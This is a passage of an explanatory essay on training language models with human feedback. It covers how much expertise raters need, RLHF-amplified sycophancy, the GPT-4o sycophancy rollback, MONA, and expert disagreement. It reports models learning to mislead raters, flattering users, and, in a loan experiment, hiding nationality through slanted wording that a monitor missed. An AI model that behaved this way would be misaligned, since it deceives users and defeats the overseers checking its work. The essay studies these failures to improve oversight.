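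The team also trained models directly on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. These models became more accurate, and raters accepted their mistakes far less often than the mistakes of models trained on approval. This suggests that the faulty reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general. The study did not compare experts with lay people, so it doesn't show whether better-qualified raters would have been harder to mislead, though the programmers had relevant training and their error rate still rose by 14 points.

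### A replication that reached the opposite result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. During training on the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it couldn't check an argument against it. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't include enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, the model could learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly.

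Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original result, in which reward rose but accuracy did not. When they then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the original shortened passages, accuracy barely improved, though the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

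The replication covered only one of the three cases in the table and did not repeat the human study. The critics also found shortened inputs in roughly a third of cases in the programming task, but doubted that these explained most of the effect there. They accept the general claim that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

The original team's reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. The team said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. It had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The original paper should have said so, and the critics are right that a competent developer would usually try to avoid these conditions.

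Still, a judge who can't check an argument against the evidence is realistic, much like a rater with no medical training judging a claim about cardiology. Together, the two studies suggest that training on approval improves accuracy when the judge can recognise a correct answer, and may improve only persuasiveness when the judge can't. The percentages in the table shouldn't be treated as typical of commercial training.

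*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study, found a similar pattern on different tasks. It reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common. It did not measure how often raters accepted wrong answers, so it does not replicate the human study.

### When raters reward agreement

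Researchers have worked out the mathematics of one systematic error, sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training. This training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers always score one point more than answers that correct the user. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 2, and 83% at β = 3. The raters' preference is the same in each case, but stronger training turns it into a much larger change in behaviour. When the score gap varies, light training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, but strong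 training can increase it even when their average is lower, if a few agreeing answers score very highly.

The researchers trace the difference in reward to the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction, not to how often agreement wins. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. In nine of the comparisons, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the reward model favours correction on average. A few cases in which nearly everyone spots the error can offset many mild preferences for agreement.

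To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a hint of the user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. They used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they picked the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy increased with the number of candidates for these prompts and decreased for the others. Rewarding approval therefore favors accuracy in most of these cases and sycophancy in a large minority. The experiment measured reward models, so it shows the raters' bias only indirectly.

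Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. They may prefer an answer that seems supportive even when they know it is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake. Choosing raters who know the subject should reduce shared mistakes but might not affect the preference for supportive answers. The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because that person is the most likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt.

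### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can rate the answers they get by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI used these clicks as an additional reward when training an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, 2025, three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Despite these subjective doubts, OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

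The testers were right to have doubts, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. They were experienced model designers, so they were experts in how the model should behave, not in the subjects users asked about. The thumbs-up signal was only one of several changes to training. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

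The users and testers judged whole answers and the model's general manner and were not asked to check its reasoning, so the episode is only indirect evidence about process feedback. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. It said afterwards that it would add one and would block future releases over such problems even when users' ratings were good.

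## Whether judging reasoning takes more expertise than judging answers

The people who rated the GPT-4o update judged whole answers. People who check the reasoning might judge better, but only if they know enough to check it. Judging reasoning nearly always takes more expertise than comparing an answer with an answer key, which a program can often do. Without a key, the difference can shrink or even reverse, because checking the answer may require working through the problem anyway.

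### One patient, eight judgements

Suppose a 60-year-old man feels tired, and a blood test shows too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. His ferritin, which reflects the body's iron stores, is also low. A model diagnoses iron-deficiency anaemia, gives slow bleeding in the gut as the likely cause, and recommends iron tablets and a camera examination of the stomach and bowel. The advice is sensible, but the model's reasoning wrongly treats the low ferritin as a sign of inflammation, which tends to raise ferritin.

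| What the rater can compare with | To judge the answer, the rater must know | To judge the reasoning, the rater must know |
|---|---|---|
| A key that gives the diagnosis | Whether the model's wording means the same as the key's | What ferritin measures, what else causes anaemia and how to rule it out |
| No key, but a result within weeks: does his haemoglobin recover? | What counts as recovery, and whether he took the tablets | All of the above, and what a recovery would leave unexplained |
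| No key, and a result only after years: was the bowel examination necessary? | How often such anaemia comes from cancer, since the rater has to predict | The same, and whether each step towards the recommendation holds |
| No key, and no result ever: would he have done better with a different choice? | The benefits and risks of both choices, and what he cares about | The same, and whether the model weighed them properly |

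A rater with an answer key makes the same comparison whether results come soon, late or never. If later tests contradict the key, somebody can correct it, but a wrong key to a question that never gets a result may stay wrong permanently. A rater who has only the key also passes the false statement about ferritin, because the diagnosis matches.

Similarly, a good blood test a month later supports the treatment, but not the model's explanation of where the iron went. Iron tablets can raise the man's haemoglobin even while a tumour in his bowel bleeds slowly.

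If the model had instead advised him to skip the examination, a missed cancer might take years to cause symptoms. A rater who can't wait that long has to predict the outcome, which takes most of the knowledge needed to check the argument. In the last row, waiting doesn't help at all, because nobody can observe how this man would have fared with the other choice.

Judging reasoning therefore takes more expertise than judging answers when a reliable key or a result that arrives quickly lets somebody grade the answer without understanding it. It can take less when grading the answer would mean solving the problem, provided that the reasoning consists of claims the rater can check one at a time. If raters compare each step with a reference solution, as DeepMind's raters could, much of the expertise must come from whoever wrote that solution.

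### Right answers with unsound reasoning

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reach the right answer to a mathematics problem with an invalid proof. They took 112 competition problems with known final answers, kept only the solutions with the right answer, and had people judge whether each proof was valid. Three models had similar final-answer accuracy, but when a valid proof was also required, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8%, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. On harder questions, a larger share of the right answers had faulty proofs.

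Anyone who can read a number can mark the answers to these problems, but to judge the proofs the team chose 13 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, or had reached the final stages of selection for it. In the full collection of 5,062 proofs, about 84% of the problems were at high-school level. The team gave undergraduate problems only to judges qualified to assess them.

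Judges could also abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted, an option Google's contractors had lost. Abstaining keeps uninformed verdicts out of the data. But if nobody labels the convoluted proofs, a reward model learns little about them, and a model trained on its scores may start to write more of them.

Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. When both overlooked the same error, they counted as agreeing, so the true error rate is probably higher.

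A reference solution may not greatly reduce the expertise needed to judge a proof. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight AI judges the official solution along with the proof, the judges' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, with no significant gain. Some of the models may already have known the solutions, and people might benefit more. But a proof can take a different approach from the official solution, which then gives the judge little help.

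Even mathematicians often disagree about what is wrong with a research-level argument. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 problems from mathematicians, who also graded the models' proofs for their own problems. One problem is to find a formula that counts certain graphs. A program can check a follow-up answer, such as the count of 114 in one case, but somebody grading the argument has to check that it counts every graph exactly once, despite the symmetries between them.

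The team tested the grading by having several people independently grade solutions to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 70.4% on whether there was a calculation error and 66.7% on whether the logic was incorrect. Their overall grades, on a scale from 0 to 3, were identical 56.2% of the time and within one point of each other 89.6% of the time.

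These percentages don't directly measure how much expertise each kind of judging takes. Two graders who each flagged 40% of solutions at random would agree 52% of the time, so 66.7% is not far above chance. The 93.7% may also be inflated if one verdict was much more common than the other. The team excluded comparisons where a grader chose "not sure" or "not applicable", which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Two graders may also agree that a proof fails but classify the same fault differently, one as bad logic and the other as a misunderstood concept.

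The reasons for the disagreements are better evidence. Schmitt and colleagues found that the second person to grade a solution sometimes marked it incorrect because they didn't know that a result the model had cited existed and applied. These graders could presumably follow the argument, but they raised false alarms because they lacked specialised knowledge. They couldn't safely have given the model the benefit of the doubt either, because models also invent results and often present a crucial step as "well-known". Someone grading the reasoning therefore has to know the literature or look up the citation, which someone comparing final answers doesn't need to do.

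The team expects the problem to be rarer among the main graders, who wrote the questions and know the field better. It also found that, across 40 problems with both a final-answer question and a proof, the models' final-answer scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with the graders' marks for the proofs, and so accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those marks.

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-4V on 207 multiple-choice questions about medical images from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, and physicians without reference materials did so 77.8% of the time. Physicians then found flaws in the rationales behind 35.5% of the model's correct answers. Among all its correct answers, the model had misread the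 image in 27.2%, reasoned badly in 12.4% and recalled medical knowledge wrongly in 8.9%. GPT-4V is long obsolete, so these rates don't describe current models.

Nine physicians reviewed the rationales, each in their own specialty, with the official answer and explanation in front of them. Physicians who had answered more of the questions correctly tended to find more hidden flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917. We would expect this if finding a flaw takes much the same knowledge as solving the case. But the correlation comes from only nine people who judged different questions, and the model may have made more mistakes in some specialties than in others.

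Some details suggest that judging a rationale can be easier than judging an answer. Jin and colleagues recruited a second physician for 34 cases. The two physicians agreed more about the model's step-by-step reasoning (kappa 0.698) than about which answer to choose without reference materials (0.523), probably because they had the official explanation only when they judged the reasoning. Some flaws also took no medical training to find, such as when the model counted three CT images where there were two.

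### The expertise behind the key

Grading against a key takes little expertise only because someone with more expertise wrote the key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of advanced academic knowledge, shows how this can go wrong. Its 2,500 questions came from experts in dozens of subjects. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer. Graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on the rest, and then the organisers and expert reviewers decided which to approve.

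In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an audit that compared the exam's answers with published research. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists had made only a few short-lived atoms of it, and it may be neither a gas nor chemically noble.

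The experts who approved these answers may have known enough to catch the mistakes. FutureHouse pointed out that reviewers didn't have to verify a rationale in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. The audit is therefore better evidence about that review process than about what experts can do. A developer who pays an expert to approve an answer key should ask whether the expert worked through the problem or only read the answer.

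The entry rule probably raised the share of wrong answer keys. If a question's key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question gets through. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, that models correctly answer 80% of the rest, and that they never match a wrong key. Then 19 questions with right keys and all 5 with wrong keys get through, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

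A later review of the whole test, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by the team's own experts at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The share of original answer keys that were right could be higher than the 27% of questions accepted unchanged, because many faults were in the wording of the question and some of the uncertain items may be good. For each uncertain item, the team recorded the kind of specialist needed to settle it.

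Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original question or answer had been wrong. A model trained on the faulty keys would have received no reward for many right answers. Someone who reads the reasoning could catch these errors, because a sound argument for a different answer is evidence against the key. But a rater needs considerable expertise to overrule a key that other experts have approved.

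### When nobody has a key

Lightman and colleagues had PRM800K's raters stop at the first mistake partly to keep labeling costs similar for process and outcome feedback. They argued that without an easy-to-check answer, "determining the correctness of a solution is equivalent to identifying its first mistake". They expected easy-to-check answers to be less common in more complex subjects than in the mathematics they used.

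Some answers are easy to test even without an answer key, so process feedback can still take more expertise than outcome feedback when there is no key. In the algebra problem that OpenAI showed its raters, anyone can try a numerator of 14, get a denominator of 35 and see that 14/35 is 2/5, as the problem requires, without following the algebra.

People can also know that an answer is wrong without finding the mistake. A well-known trick proof appears to show that 1 equals 2 by dividing both sides of an equation by an expression that equals zero. Readers reject the conclusion, but many can't say which line is wrong. In such cases, judging the reasoning takes more skill than judging the answer, even for readers without an answer key.

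Written reasoning can also make the judgement easier. The bare diagnosis "iron-deficiency anaemia" gives a rater without medical training almost nothing to check. If the model adds that inflammation lowers ferritin, the rater can look this up and find that it is false, even without being able to diagnose anaemia. Each step also takes the earlier ones as given, so the rater answers a much smaller question than the original.

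But this reduces the expertise needed to reject reasoning more than the expertise needed to endorse it. A rater can reject an argument after finding one false step, but to endorse it, they have to be satisfied with every step and notice anything that is missing. For example, a model reasoning about anaemia may fail to consider thalassaemia, an inherited disorder that can also cause it. A rater who has never heard of thalassaemia could confirm every sentence in the model's reasoning and still miss the omission.

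The hardest step determines how much a single rater must know. If nine steps need only arithmetic and the tenth needs a blood specialist, a rater who knows only arithmetic can't responsibly endorse the whole argument. A developer could split the steps among several raters so that only one has to be a specialist. But someone still has to judge whether the steps together establish the conclusion, and splitting them up doesn't make that judgement easier.

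### Judging a plan before its results

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued that developers should supervise the reasoning behind long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, because data on outcomes are difficult or impossible to get. People already trust some work because of the reasoning behind it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though no such telescope had been deployed before.

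Stuhlmüller and Byun worked through whether iron supplements would help or harm a particular person. The first steps are to clarify the question and search for studies. For each study, somebody checks whether it addresses the question, whether its participants resemble the person, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. The last step is to combine the studies that pass or, if none do, to relax the question and search again.

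A person trained to read medical studies could check most of this without being a blood specialist, and without waiting to see what happens to the patient. Whoever designs the process needs much of the expertise instead. If the designer forgot to ask about dosage, for example, a rater could approve every step of a review that recommends far too much iron. Stuhlmüller and Byun called their example "far from a great process".

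Early results can be worse than none because they can mislead. Stuhlmüller and Byun compared two ways to train an AI business adviser. One rewards decisions that look good in hindsight, by measures such as returns. The other rewards decisions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, with AI tools to help the supervisor evaluate them. If the adviser recommended cutting maintenance at a factory, profits might rise for three years before the machines failed. Anyone could read the early profits, but they would support the wrong verdict. An engineer could object on the first day, but a supervisor who doesn't understand machines would do no better than someone judging by the early profits.

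Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that a developer can almost always improve a system's score on a single measure by training directly for it. Their second reason to avoid this was that a capable system will eventually find ways to game the measure.

Google DeepMind developed this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can get credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a model can learn a multi-step strategy that no human understands. With MONA, an action receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, based on how useful the overseer expects it to be. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step.

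In one experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the model got roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

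MONA works only if the overseer doesn't base approval on what actually happens. In a variation of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The hidden hints returned, because summaries with hints led to better results. The overseer therefore has to judge the plan rather than run it and check how it turned out.

How much overseers must know depends on the kind of approval they give. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, so they must be able to do the task. The team expects a less demanding version, in which overseers estimate how useful a step will be if the model carries on, to be the right choice in many cases. This version is less demanding because people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to devise and execute one.

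An overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result. The overseer would then need less expertise, but the advisers may answer a slightly different question. In the loan example, traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the model will score well, but never mention why.

Developers also have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. If one step contains a whole business plan, MONA does not protect against flaws in that plan. It also does not stop a model from earning approval by flattering the overseer, since this takes only one step.

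The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. When the team added random errors to the approval signal in a simple simulated world, an agent could still learn the intended behaviour, although with larger errors it had to consider rewards further ahead. Approval in all these experiments came from language models and formulas, not people, so the results support the idea of approval in advance but don't show how much a human overseer would need to know.

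MONA can also keep an AI from learning good actions that its overseer lacks the expertise to recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that made sense at the time would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose strategies humans can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, both because of this drawback and because the risks are still limited.

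### What a known result does to the judge

When a result is available, a developer has to decide whether to show it to the people judging the reasoning. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, gives a reason for caution. In one of its cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that keeps him from working. Bypass surgery would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate.

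Some of the undergraduates in the study read that the operation succeeded, and others that the patient died. They rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient lived, although they already knew everything relevant that the physician had known, so the outcome was no further evidence of the quality of the decision. Participants who were asked said they shouldn't take the outcome into account, but they did so anyway. The study didn't compare students with physicians, so it doesn't show whether medical expertise would have prevented this bias.

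This bias could affect any rater who knows the answer, including PRM800K's raters and Jin's physicians. They may judge good reasoning too harshly when it leads to a wrong answer and weak reasoning too generously when it leads to a right one. As a precaution, raters could judge the reasoning before they see the correct answer, then have a chance to revise their verdict, with both verdicts kept.

Hindsight can still be useful. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and others proposed showing raters the simulated consequences of an AI's advice, to stop models from earning approval with advice that only sounds good. Farquhar and colleagues object that this would again reward strategies that nobody understands. But their own method, MONA, addresses a different problem. It is meant to prevent a model from gaming its results over several steps, while simulated consequences could help a rater who can't see why a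 single piece of advice is bad.

Results can replace expertise only if there are enough of them. If 8% of patients die after good advice about surgery and 12% after poor advice, one death is very weak evidence of which kind of advice a doctor gives. A specialist might find the flaw in the poor advice by reading it once, but someone relying on results would need to follow nearly 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

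*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), by the economist Andrea Prat, gives an economic argument for the opposite view. It distinguishes between observing an expert's action and observing its consequences. When experts want to appear able, observing their actions can lead them to ignore useful information of their own and do what people expect an able expert to do.

An example with two diseases shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all doctors are always right, the other half are right 60% of the time, and no doctor knows which kind they are. One disease accounts for 70% of cases and the other for 30%. When a doctor's findings point to the rarer disease, the patient has it 63% of the time, so the doctor should diagnose it.

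Now suppose the judge sees only the diagnosis and assumes that doctors report their findings honestly. Excellent doctors diagnose the rarer disease in 30% of cases and weaker ones in 46%, because many of the weaker doctors' diagnoses of it are mistaken. If a doctor names the rarer disease, the judge's estimate of the chance that the doctor is excellent falls from 50% to 39%. If the doctor names the common one, it rises to 56%. A doctor who wants approval will always name the common disease, even when the findings favour the rarer one.

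If the judge later learns which disease the patient had, the judge raises the estimate to 62.5% for a correct diagnosis and lowers it to zero for a wrong one, whichever disease the doctor named. The doctor then does best by following the findings.

Prat's model concerns people with careers, but an AI trained on approval could face a similar incentive. If raters can't assess the evidence for an unusual conclusion, they may reward reasoning that resembles what a competent expert normally writes. The mathematicians who rejected proofs because they didn't recognise a cited result may have made this kind of mistake.

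The problem is less serious if the rater can evaluate the findings, since the rater then doesn't have to guess the doctor's ability from the diagnosis. To reward unusual but correct reasoning, a developer may therefore need either a rater with specialised knowledge or a result that somebody can check later. Without either, process feedback may teach the model to give the conventional answer.

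## When experts disagree, and when expertise does not settle who should judge

Raters with the right specialised knowledge may still reach different verdicts on the same piece of reasoning. More expertise will settle some of these disagreements, such as those where one rater missed an error. Others will remain, because experts also differ about what good reasoning requires and how to weigh one aim against another.

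### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and heavy drinking. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the replies. The psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then worked alone without knowing which model had written each reply. They scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities.

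The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and by convention values under 0.40 are considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Agreement was lowest on whether a reply respected the limits of an AI's role. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this quality. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

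The interviews also revealed broader differences. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C emphasised cultural context, and that an AI doesn't have information about how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, not because of measurement error.

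This is convincing for the AI's role, where C's scores follow a clear rule, but the rubric probably made the disagreement look worse. Under the rubric, a reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. If the rubric had asked about the disclaimer and the referral separately, A and C would probably have agreed on what the reply contained. They would still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters, but a developer could have seen that this was the dispute.

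The evidence for three distinct philosophies is weaker on the other qualities. C gave high scores for harm, and a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues interpret those scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others. People can also explain choices well after the fact, as Wu's participants did when they defended answers they had rejected. And each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

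### Therapy, law and mathematics

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that how much experts disagree depends heavily on the question. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) studied cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a client examine the thoughts behind their distress. At each turn of a conversation, a model drafted three replies. One acknowledged the user's feelings, one asked about the thought behind them, and one offered another way to see the situation. The model then picked one, and eight reviewers could keep its choice, prefer another draft or reject all three.

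The reviewers' agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.02 to 0.12 depending on the model. They agreed somewhat more on how strongly a reply used questioning (0.10 to 0.43), perhaps because questions are easy to spot. Some reviewers may have known less about therapy than others, since the panel included three psychology students and a professor with a background in computer science. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the low agreement to mean that judging which reply is appropriate is inherently subjective.

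The legal experts in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) agreed with one another much more. The disagreement in the title is between a legal expert and software. The software predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and two methods then highlighted the passages that seemed to explain each prediction. The expert judged these passages neither supportive nor sufficient in nine of ten cases for one method and seven of ten for the other. Many were meaningless fragments, such as part of a date.

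In a trial on five other cases, the legal experts judged whether each highlighted passage supported the Court's finding. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 for one method and 0.53 for the other. Five cases are few, but there are good reasons to expect lawyers to agree more here than the psychiatrists did. They had already worked through twelve pilot decisions, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines. Their question was also narrower, because they only had to say whether a passage supported the Court's decision that a violation had occurred, whereas psychiatry has no equivalent authority to decide which reply was right.

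Experts can disagree about standards even in mathematics. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians were. Most of those who had accepted it didn't change their verdict when the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

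### Error, missing knowledge and different standards

This last result helps separate three causes of disagreement. A rater may overlook an error, as often happened when the judges of the Open Proof Corpus disagreed. A rater may lack specialist knowledge, like the IMProofBench graders who rejected proofs because they didn't recognise a cited result. Or both raters may understand the argument fully but apply different standards, as the mathematicians apparently did.

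Namazov and colleagues found that the training portion of an older dataset of human rights cases listed 3,549 cases as having no violation, but only 652 of them belonged there. The Court had declared most of the others inadmissible, which means that it never decided whether a violation had occurred. Anyone who knows how the Court works would reject the "no violation" label for these cases, whatever their legal philosophy.

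A developer can often tell why raters disagree by finding out what changes their minds. A rater who overlooked an error will usually concede when a colleague points to the line, as will one who lacked a fact when shown a reliable source for it. If neither has any effect, the raters probably have different standards. The test isn't perfect, since people can cling to mistakes or give way to a confident colleague without being persuaded. Having raters score some items again a few weeks later would help show how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

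### What each rule does with a split verdict

The developer still has to turn the verdicts into a reward. Suppose a man writes that he is drinking more and that his wife wants him to cut back. One reply advises him to see a doctor but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI. A and B give it a 4, and C gives it a 2. A second version adds a reminder that it comes from an AI. A gives it a 4 again, B finds it colder and gives it a 3, and C gives it a 4. These scores are invented, though a 4 from A and a 2 from C was a common combination in the study.

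The table converts scores to rewards by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so a score of 1 earns 0 and a score of 5 earns 1.

| Rule | Without the reminder (4, 4, 2) | With the reminder (4, 3, 4) | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.67 | Add the reminder |
| Majority score | 0.75 | 0.75 | Nothing |
| Adjudication, if B's view prevails | 0.75 | 0.50 | Leave it out |
| Adjudication, if C's view prevails | 0.25 | 0.75 | Add it |
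| Abstention when scores differ by more than 1 | No reward | 0.67 | Nothing about this choice |
| Keep the distribution | 0.75 from two raters, 0.25 from one | 0.75 from two raters, 0.50 from one | Depends on a later rule |
| Jury with half its weight on C's standard | 0.50 | 0.69 | Add it, with a stronger incentive |

The same three people can therefore teach the model to add the reminder, teach it to leave the reminder out, or teach it nothing, depending on how developers combine their judgments. Jafari and colleagues rightly call this aggregation a policy choice, although developers often treat it as a neutral statistical step.

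Averaging and majority voting work badly when one rater has noticed something that the others missed. If two mathematicians accept a proof and a third offers a counterexample to one of its steps, a majority vote would accept the proof even if the counterexample is correct. Somebody should check the counterexample, and if it holds, the proof should get no reward.

When standards differ, averaging scores can select a reply that nobody likes best. Suppose A scores three replies 5, 4 and 1, while C scores them 1, 3 and 5. The averages are 3, 3.5 and 3, so the middle reply wins. This may be a sensible compromise, like a short reminder in place of a long one. But if two therapists recommend different courses of treatment, combining half of each may be worse than following either one in full.

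Adjudication suits disagreements that come from errors or missing knowledge, because there are facts to find out. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would have helped their psychiatrists. One of them would have had to give up a defensible view, and longer discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgement. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Still, a discussion could at least have separated the question of the disclaimer from that of the referral.

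A developer who drops contested replies may lose more of the cases that matter most. The psychiatrists' scores deviated from their average by about 0.60 points on replies about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, compared with 0.46 on replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review.

Keeping the full distribution of experts' answers preserves their disagreement. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, needed one definitive answer to each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A modern reward model could predict each ethicist's answer separately. But the chatbot has to write one reply, so someone still has to decide which ethicist's predicted answer counts.

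*Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, makes this decision explicit. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would label an item. The developer chooses which people or groups sit on a jury, and in what proportions, and the system predicts the jury's verdict. A developer who wants to detect online abuse could give more seats to groups that are often its targets. When practitioners tried the system, the juries they chose changed 14% of the outcomes. The method doesn't determine which jury is right, but it lets anyone who wants to object see the developer's choice. It also requires accurate predictions for each juror, which are hard to get when only three experts have provided ratings.

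Jafari and colleagues recommend a similar step when collecting ratings. Experts would first state their clinical approach, and the developer would store it with their scores. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits people in immediate danger. The developer of a general chatbot can't do this so easily, because they don't know who will use it.

### Who counts as an expert on morality?

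On moral questions, competent people can agree on the facts and the logic and still reach different conclusions. One response is to judge the quality of the reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas, from whether to force oneself to eat a friend's unappealing meal to whether an AI agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3 and covers a single point, such as whether the reasoning considers a particular person's interests. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria.

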